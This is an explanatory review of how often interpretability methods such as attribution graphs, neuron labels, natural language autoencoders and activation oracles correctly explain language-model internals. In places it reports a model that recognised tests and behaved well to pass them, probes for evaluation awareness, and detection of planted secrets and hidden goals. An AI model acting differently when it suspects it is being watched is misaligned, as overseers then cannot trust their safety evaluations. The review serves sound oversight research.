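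For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the aunt-and-uncle features from the scores of 3% to 10% of the heads made the model suggest generic aunt names instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the option 1945. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer.

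Attention tracing solved only part of the multiple-choice problem, because error nodes hid how the "correct answer" features arose. Kamath and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied. They present case studies but don't report a success rate, so it is unclear how much attention tracing would raise the original success rate of about a quarter of prompts.

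Error nodes alone can also make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph of Haiku's refusal of a malware request disguised with erratic capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features came from. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind.

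The problem also appeared outside Anthropic. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, who had rebuilt the method for small open models. The researchers reproduced many of the original findings and generally got sensible graphs, but in many cases error nodes were "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important steps. They don't say what share of graphs this affected.

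Some explanations depend on inactive features, which attribution graphs leave out by default. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works when the researcher can guess a useful comparison, but graphs are most valuable when researchers don't yet have a guess.

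Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. The model may have a general mechanism for saying "during" that the transcoder has split among many features, each for a different context. Larger transcoders made the features less general, so using them to reduce the error nodes can make the splitting worse.

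Attribution graphs are still complex after pruning, and simplifying them further leaves out more of the computation. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. This score is higher when less of the graph depends on error nodes or pruned nodes. The default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and cutting to 27 nodes lowered the score to 0.58.

Finally, a graph may be clear but wrong about the mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other through many layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated steps, so its graph didn't show the reinforcement. If the original model works by such reinforcement, the simpler graph misrepresents it. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's collaborators raise a similar concern about addition.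 Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix, but the graphs showed lookup tables.

### Automating the labels and groups

Labelling and grouping features by hand takes time, and the researcher's expectations can influence the result. Work by hand was still normal in 2026. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, human experts derived the final circuit from each graph. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated both labelling and grouping for graphs made of neurons.

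The system first measures how much each prompt token contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. It groups neurons that are similar on both measures, so neurons with the same input but opposite effects should end up in different groups. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. Language models then write several descriptions of each group's inputs and several of its outputs, and score each set by simulation. The system keeps the best description from each set.

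Arora and colleagues tested this on the state-capital task, where people had already interpreted the circuit. Across eight groups, the automated descriptions scored about the same as the human ones on inputs (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and higher on outputs (0.81 against 0.65). Some of the lead on outputs may come from keeping the best of several attempts. For the "say Austin" group, the automated description did worse than the human one on inputs (0.44 against 0.67).

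These scores show that a system can describe the parts of a circuit that people already understand. They don't show whether it can do so for a random prompt, and a researcher still has to choose the number of groups. Even if the system describes each group well, it may not explain the whole response well, because the graph may be missing the important step.

### Coverage scores over many prompts

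Researchers have measured how much graphs depend on error nodes for far more prompts than they have interpreted by hand. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of all paths to the output that starts at a prompt token rather than an error node.

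Suppose a graph is a single chain of three steps, from a token through two features to the output. At every step, 80% of the input comes from the chain and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80, the share at each step. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because an error at any step interrupts the path. Longer chains therefore lower the replacement score even when each step is equally accurate.

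One pair of example graphs shows the same pattern. Completeness was nearly equal with a cross-layer transcoder (0.80) and with separate transcoders for each layer (0.78), but replacement was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and only 0.37 with the per-layer ones. Cross-layer features also tend to shorten paths. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

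Ameisen and colleagues systematically compared transcoders on 260 prompts drawn at random from pretraining text. To avoid trivial predictions, they kept only prompts where the 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Examples include "summer" after "stay and work in her lab over the" and "luck" after "Good". Cross-layer transcoders had better average scores than per-layer ones, and larger transcoders improved the scores with diminishing returns. Of the prompts in the study, these are the closest to a random sample, but they exclude the model's mistakes and its most confident predictions, and the comparison didn't use Haiku.

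More recent designs have improved the scores only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports averages over 100 prompts. With a fixed number of active features per layer, the replacement score was 0.577 and the completeness score was 0.894. When the layers shared a common budget of active features, the scores rose to 0.617 and 0.902. With the shared budget, 38% of the influence on the output still starts at error nodes.

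The interpretable features in a circuit sometimes can't produce the model's behaviour on their own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes work on feature circuits in which removing the error nodes, which represent what the features don't capture, severely disrupted the model.

A graph can score high even if nobody understands the response, because the scores count every feature as explained, including those that nobody can interpret. The scores also don't account for how the attention patterns arose. If the "Sally" features supplied all the input to the output "Sally", the graph could get a perfect score without explaining why the model chose that name. Conversely, a graph that scores low because it has many error nodes can still reveal an important step, as several of the published case studies did.

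The scores can fall while other measures of quality improve. In the August 2025 replication, researchers fine-tuned a GPT-2 transcoder to make the replacement model's predictions more like the original's. A standard measure of the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20, which is an improvement, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705.

To test whether the graph's connections are real, Ameisen and colleagues set each feature to zero in the original model on 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later features. The influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, which is good evidence that the graphs contain information about the original model. But when they disturbed the two models in the same way, the responses were similar one layer later and diverged considerably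 over further layers, so long chains of reasoning in a graph are less certain than single steps.

### Consistency across examples of a task

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and the same task may involve different units on another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in three languages. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The mechanism seemed to be shared, although many of the important features differed between prompts.

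Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this on a larger scale, using 1,000 examples for each of six tasks on five models. The tasks included addition, logic and science questions. Some of their circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and others of single neurons, so they aren't attribution graphs made from transcoder features.

For each example, they estimated every unit's importance by comparing the prompt with a slightly altered one that has a different answer. The top 10% of units formed the example's circuit. Units that appeared in at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit. Consistency is then:

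reuse = average of (units shared by the example's and the task's circuits / units in the example's circuit)

If an example's circuit has 23 components and 20 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 87%. To measure specificity, the researchers set the task's circuit to zero, recorded the fall in accuracy on that task, and subtracted the average fall from removing the other tasks' circuits. A difference near zero means that removing a task's own circuit reduces accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit.

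| Units | Method for estimating importance | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were consistent but not specific, while the neuron circuits were the opposite. Components are reused so often partly because they are large. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so each circuit contains about 23, and over 90% of the components in its EAP-IG task circuits are MLP blocks. If the circuits for individual examples have a similar makeup, each includes about 22 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so any two must share at least 18.

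Because few neurons are reused across prompts, a list of neurons from one prompt is a poor guide to the next. The model may still solve each example the same way, since different neurons could do the same job, as with the "during" features. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits.

The circuits also depended heavily on the method. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means no units in common. When Li and Subramani used EAP-IG on two different tasks, the circuits had an overlap of 0.56. A circuit can therefore be highly consistent across examples partly because the method keeps selecting the same units.

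Consistency doesn't measure understanding either. A computer can find the same 20 components in 1,000 examples without anyone knowing what they do. And a good explanation of the Dallas prompt may not extend to other questions about capitals, so researchers can't treat the share of prompts they can explain as the share of tasks they can explain.

### No later rate for random prompts

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no study that draws prompts at random, has people interpret the graphs, and reports how often they succeed. Users of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, had already made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the 2025 replication, but they chose the prompts themselves. *CodeCircuit* (2026) computes graphs in bulk to predict whether AI-written code is correct, which doesn't require anyone to understand them. It also skips prompts longer than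 550 characters, so even a random sample of its graphs would represent only short prompts.

The 260 prompts from the methods paper would be a better starting point. Raters could study each graph for a fixed time, then predict how several interventions would change the model's answer. A graph would pass if enough predictions were correct. Some raters could receive the graph for a different prompt, as in the control with swapped explanations. At one to two hours per graph, each rater would need 60 to 120 hours for a sample of 60.

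## Accuracy of explanations that a trained model writes for single activations

Since late 2025, several groups have trained language models to describe activation vectors in words. Such a model writes fluent text about any vector, so every randomly chosen target gets an explanation. Researchers then need to check how much of the text is true.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from those passages alone. Together they resemble a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the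 list of feature activations.

Training minimises the reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Here h is the real activation vector, scaled to length 1, z is the explanation, and ĥ(z) is the vector that the reconstructor predicts from z. The reconstructor is trained by regression. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

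This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the passage before each activation and guessed what a language model would be thinking about at that point. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to this initial style.

The researchers measure the result by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

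FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The vector h̄ is the mean activation. Always predicting the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.50 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished autoencoders for three Claude models.

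### Why good reconstruction doesn't make each claim true

The FVE compares vectors, so it shows only that the text contains enough information to recover much of the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly, as a passport number identifies a person without describing them.

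The FVE is also an average, and a few correct statements may account for most of it. If a passage's topic determines most of its activation, an explanation with the right topic and an invented name will still reconstruct the activation well. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this with a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in explanations of web text, one at a time, with false alternatives and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got worse for 1.6% to 4.2% of claims, depending on the threshold, and for 2.1% at the middle threshold.

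The true share of specific claims that are in the activation is probably higher than 2.1%, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be there only 28% of the time. If it misses specific claims equally often, the true share would be about 7.5%. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general topic.

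A false claim can help reconstruction. In small models trained on artificial text with known content, Dingeto found false wording that the reconstructor relied on. For example, a verbaliser might write "mirror" whenever a story mentions a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". For the parts of the text with such codes, the reconstruction depended on the wording in 53% to 89% of cases. This fell to 8% to 23% with a separately trained reconstructor.

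Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their own autoencoders, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But a paraphrase keeps any false claims in an explanation, so this check could miss codes like the ones Dingeto found.

### How often claims about the text were false

Researchers call such false statements confabulations. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on text similar to its training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims about the text from each explanation and judged whether they were true. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about specific details, such as quotations.

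Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the passage didn't name.

These percentages are for individual claims. The success rate for whole explanations depends on how many of their claims must be true. Suppose an explanation makes five thematic claims, each with an independent 64% chance of being true. All five would be true in about 11% of such explanations, and at least one would be true in over 99%.

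The researchers explained the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the explanations for earlier tokens. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

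### Claims about what the model believes

The judge could check claims about the text by reading it. Explanations also contain claims about what the model believes, which nobody can observe directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they used explanations to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested.

The researchers explained the activations at 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 explanations suggested that the model suspected it was being evaluated. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never voiced any suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

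The share of flagged transcripts depends heavily on the number of tokens. If each explanation has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of flagging a transcript by mistake is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A false-alarm rate of 1% per explanation would flag 39% of transcripts. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model holds the belief.

They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, which raised or lowered the share of flagged transcripts. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower that share. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state that merely tracks how artificial a prompt looks would respond the same way. The experiments are good evidence that the explanations reflect some difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that this difference is a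 belief.

Editing an explanation tests it more directly. The researchers tested Opus 4.6 on the poem in which an earlier Claude model had planned to rhyme with "rabbit". In the explanation for the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended roughly half the time, although some of the new lines were odd.

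The result supports the claim that the model was planning a rhyme, but not everything else in the explanation. Explanations for the same poem quoted a nonexistent introductory line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". The researchers also chose the poem as a case study, so the 50% isn't a success rate for explanations in general.

### Independent tests of natural language autoencoders

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model judge compared each claim in an explanation with the text before the activation. Another saw only the explanation and either answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, or picked the text's real continuation from ten options.

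| Model explained | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Accuracy on questions about the text | Accuracy at picking the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

An explanation can be useful even if most of its claims are false. One source text in the study gives the real name of a singer whose stage name is Jonn Hart. The explanation included three different names, all wrong, but a reader could still tell from it that the text was revealing somebody's real name.

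The problem may be smaller than the first column suggests. A claim counts as unsupported if the earlier text neither states nor implies it, and this could include accurate claims about what the model predicts will come next.

Lek and colleagues also trained autoencoders on three open models with Anthropic's recipe. False claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The studies used different models and judges, so it isn't clear which pattern is more typical.

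The training loss does not reward some correct information. Suppose an explanation correctly narrows an activation down to two opposite directions. Their average is zero, so the best single guess is no more accurate than before and the explanation earns no extra reward. Lek and colleagues designed a reward that accounts for all the activations compatible with an explanation. With this reward, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus.

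In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) came closest to sampling activations at random. They took one random position from each of 1,000 documents, two thirds of them web pages and the rest chatbot conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the explanations' claims about the preceding text. They excluded claims about what would come next.

Adding a reward for true claims in a short final phase of training made the explanations substantially more accurate. Applying such a reward throughout training also made false claims rarer, but apparently by making the text vaguer. For an announcement from a Korean language programme, the original autoencoder wrongly named two universities, while the one trained with the reward throughout described an "academic event" that was "likely" at a university. Researchers who report the share of true claims should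 therefore also report how specific the claims are.

The same study tested whether explanations contain information that a model can't state when asked. Qwen3-8B tried to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, either from the text or from explanations of activations at random positions in that text. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording of the question. But Opus 4.8, a more capable model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, which left less for explanations to add.

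Explanations can also give no useful information beyond what is in the text. Bazzani and Mossing cite another 2026 study in which predictions of whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour were no better with several tools, including these autoencoders, than with the transcript alone.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question about one or more activation vectors instead of writing an open-ended description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The examples included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words before or after the activations.

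The researchers then tested the oracles on models with hidden knowledge that never appeared in the prompt:

- For models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.
- For a model that followed hidden instructions, it identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.
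- For facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, accuracy was about 14% on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

These rates apply only to secrets that researchers planted. Accuracy is easy to measure for those secrets because the answers are known, but nobody has a list of correct answers for a random activation from an ordinary model. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrongly and aren't trained to express uncertainty.

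Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, repeated the secret-word test with four oracles and 6,000 questions for each. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%. It also depended on the layer. For one model, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. The 6,000 questions cover only 20 secret words, so they are weaker evidence about other secrets than the large sample suggests.

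Other tests used questions closer to practical safety work. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that answers were often too vague to disprove, and confidently false when researchers pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes could also come from text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words near the activation and uses them to answer. In that case, a correct answer provides no information about the model that a reader couldn't infer from the text.

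Some poor results come from the scoring. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any question. On one task, detecting flattery of the user, an oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated cases with flattery from those without it well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

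The wording of a question can also affect the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, simply rewording the questions changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. They argue that an unprompted mention of a concept is stronger evidence than an answer to a question about it, because the oracle can use the question to make a plausible guess.

Asking an oracle how confident it is doesn't help show whether its answer is correct. In one pair of examples from Torrielli and colleagues, it reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer. Repeating the question was more informative, because the correct answer came up in 75% of 20 attempts and the incorrect one in 10%.

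Bauer and colleagues used this kind of agreement to filter answers on the secret-word task. Without the filter, 46.6% of answers were correct. When they kept only cases where at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Out of 100 cases, the filter leaves about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, compared with 47 correct and 53 wrong before filtering.

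## What low and high success rates support

OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons met the success criterion for only about one neuron in 180. The network may be too complicated to explain, but it's also possible that neurons are the wrong units to study, GPT-4 was too weak an explainer, or the criterion was too strict.

### Four explanations for a low rate

A researcher can separate these causes by changing one part of the procedure and keeping the rest the same.

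| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The units are wrong | Other units from the same network pass far more often with the same explainer and test |
| The explainer is too weak | A better explainer raises the rate for the same units on the same test |
| The criterion is too strict | Explanations that fail are still accurate enough for their intended use |
| No short description exists | Scores keep rising as explanations get longer, and short ones fail whoever writes them |

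The best evidence that neurons are the wrong units comes from comparing them with other units in the same network. In EleutherAI's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, features had a median fuzzing score of 0.81, compared with 0.55 for neurons. But a method that explains units using only the texts that activate them will underestimate how interpretable a neuron is when the neuron is best explained by its output.

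*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", though the questions look unrelated. Choi and colleagues' automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. These findings suggest that some neurons failed earlier tests because the explainer used the wrong evidence.

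In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking it against larger and smaller units. In their example, researchers could still decode which task an animal was doing from its prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for the task. Someone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed this.

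As Liu and colleagues' system revised its explanations, its pass rate on the same features rose from 8% to 80%, which is the clearest sign of a weak explainer.

Recent work on neurons supports the same conclusion. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before describing them. Given a description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

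A better explainer doesn't always help, since people's explanations scored no higher than Llama's in EleutherAI's fuzzing test.

Strictness explains only part of the low rate for GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that even its most generous measure counted only about 1.7% of the neurons as interpretable. In a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%.

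The network, the tools and the criterion all changed between the 1.7% and 90% results, so the difference doesn't measure progress. Cammarata points out that the share depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A rater could reasonably call that one job or several.

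Whether weak activations should count depends on how much they affect the model's output. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If a criterion weights every activation equally, an explanation may therefore fail because of errors that hardly affect the output.

A criterion can also be too strict because it demands a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues show why training might produce a neuron with two. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common concepts, A, B, C or D, and each predicts a different next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off:

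- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly for A and guesses among three words otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always guesses between two words. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training favours the neuron that fires for two concepts, A and B. A sparse autoencoder couldn't separate the concepts, because the neuron's activation is the same for each. The neuron fails a test that requires one concept, but "A or B" is still a short and complete description of when it fires.

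The remaining possibility is that no short description exists. To support it, a researcher could plot scores against explanation length. If a neuron's score rose from 0.2 with ten words to 0.4 with 100 and 0.6 with 1,000, and several good explainers got the same curve, the neuron would probably need a long description. None of the studies of random neurons or features described here measured such a curve.

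Short descriptions of single units could also add up to a very long description of a response. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a one-line label, someone explaining a response from the largest model would have to combine far more labels than for the smallest.

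### Why a low rate doesn't prove irreducible complexity

A low rate shows that one procedure failed to find passing explanations. Irreducible complexity is a stronger claim, that no short explanation exists to be found. If we ignore bad explanations that pass by mistake, then:

success rate = share of targets with a short explanation × share of those for which the procedure finds one and passes it

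A success rate of 5% is not enough to distinguish a case where 5% of targets have a short explanation and the procedure finds all of them from one where every target has a short explanation and the procedure finds 5% of them.

With artificial data, researchers can tell when a method misses features because they know which ones are present. A survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes an experiment with 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. The features were equally simple in both cases, and no other setting changed. For real networks, the survey lists several possible reasons for a failed search: the part of the network chosen, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data and the method of calculating activations.

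Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. After he changed the architecture, but not the model's size or training data, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The task therefore doesn't require neurons that are hard to describe. The neurons in the original network could still have been complicated, since the new version is a different network.

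### Counting features and covering the computation

Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful dictionary: people can interpret when each feature is active, they can interpret its effects, and the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. Even a high success rate over random features addresses only the first two.

The success rate counts every feature equally, so it can be far higher than the share of the dictionary's effect on the output that comes from explained features. If 90 of 100 features have good explanations, but the other 10 produce 60% of that effect, the explained features produce 40%.

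A dictionary also leaves out part of its layer. The main 2023 dictionary recovered 79% of its layer's contribution to reducing the model's loss. If explained features accounted for 40% of what such a dictionary recovered, they would cover about 32% of the layer's contribution (0.79 × 0.40). This estimate is rough because the effects of features don't simply add up.

Even 79% is hard to interpret. Loss is an average over a large amount of text, so a dictionary could miss everything the layer does in one rare situation and still score almost as well. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, raises the same difficulty. The team had spent months improving autoencoders on such measures, but they didn't know how small the error had to be, or what a given error implied about what an autoencoder could be used for.

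Explaining the parts also leaves open how they work together. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. Neurons in both hemispheres predict the animal's next movement, so each has a clear interpretation. But these interpretations fit at least three arrangements: each hemisphere may maintain the plan alone, both may hold copies, or each may depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both, activity didn't recover before the movement was due. The results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and help to restore it in the other.

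### Errors that compound

An explanation of a whole response may have many steps, and all of them may need to be right. If each of n steps is correct with probability c, and the errors are independent, then:

probability that every step is correct = cⁿ

If a researcher has 80% accuracy at each of ten steps and errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To get all ten right 90% of the time, the researcher would need about 99% accuracy at each step.

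Errors in real explanations are unlikely to be independent, because they often share a cause, such as an unusual prompt that the dictionary represents badly. Suppose each step is correct 98% of the time on half of the prompts and 62% of the time on the other half. The average is still 80%, but all ten steps are correct on about 41% of prompts, because the mistakes are concentrated in the difficult half.

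Suppose a method explains 80% of steps correctly and each prompt has ten steps. Without assuming that mistakes are independent, the share of prompts with a fully correct explanation could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It would be 80% if all the mistakes fell on the same fifth of the prompts, and 0% if every prompt had exactly two mistakes. Converting a success rate for single features into one for prompts therefore requires measuring how mistakes cluster.

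The formula also assumes that one mistake ruins the explanation. That assumption is too pessimistic when a model has several routes to the same answer, as in the Dallas example, where some features promoted "Austin" directly and others worked through Texas. A researcher who misunderstood one route might still predict the answer correctly. But duplicate routes make explanations harder to check. When researchers remove a component, later parts of the network sometimes compensate, so a component the model normally uses can appear unimportant.

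Testing the whole explanation avoids multiplying the success rates of its steps. If a researcher uses a ten-step graph to predict how the model's answer will change after an intervention, the share of correct predictions measures all the steps together, whether or not their errors are independent.

### Do researchers need to know the prevalence?

Some researchers think a method should be judged by its discoveries, whatever its success rate. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries it enables. They consider qualitative case studies the best test of a method, particularly in a field that is still looking for the right concepts. For example, failures on other prompts don't weaken the evidence that Haiku planned its "rabbit" rhyme.

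Incomplete understanding can also be useful in practice. Google DeepMind's post describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for awareness of being tested by comparing activations on a single pair of prompts, which didn't require knowing what share of the model's features they could explain. When they subtracted this direction, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

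A discovery shows what a method can find, but not what it misses. The correction to Sonnet's test awareness was only partial, so its rate of misaligned behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test could be higher than 8%. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples, but say they can't guarantee it.

This gap matters most when someone wants to claim that a model is safe. Suppose there is a probability p that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and a method would detect such a goal with probability d. If the method never gives false alarms and finds nothing, the remaining probability is:

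p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If the probability that a problem is present (p) is 20% and the probability of detecting it when present (d) is 25%, a clean result lowers the probability of a problem only to about 16%. If d is 95%, a clean result lowers that probability to about 1%. A researcher who doesn't know d can't say how reassuring a clean result is, which is the best argument for measuring coverage.

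People who defend case studies largely accept that finding no problem is weak evidence of safety. Lindsey and colleagues think it would be only a very modest update against danger. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, as optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". The disagreement is mainly about whether known coverage is a realistic goal and whether research is worthwhile without it.

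In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda argues for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Three methods that each detect half of all dangerous goals would together miss one in eight if their failures were independent. They would miss more if they shared a blind spot, for instance because all three relied on the same dictionary. A portfolio therefore reduces the need for any one method to have high coverage, but someone still has to estimate how much the methods miss together.

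A success rate over random features or ordinary prompts is a poor estimate of d. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people want interpretability partly to understand new and unexpected behaviour, so the texts used for testing matter. A method could explain 95% of ordinary prompts and still fail on the unusual ones where a model behaves dangerously. Ameisen and colleagues' graph, for example, failed on the disguised malware request.

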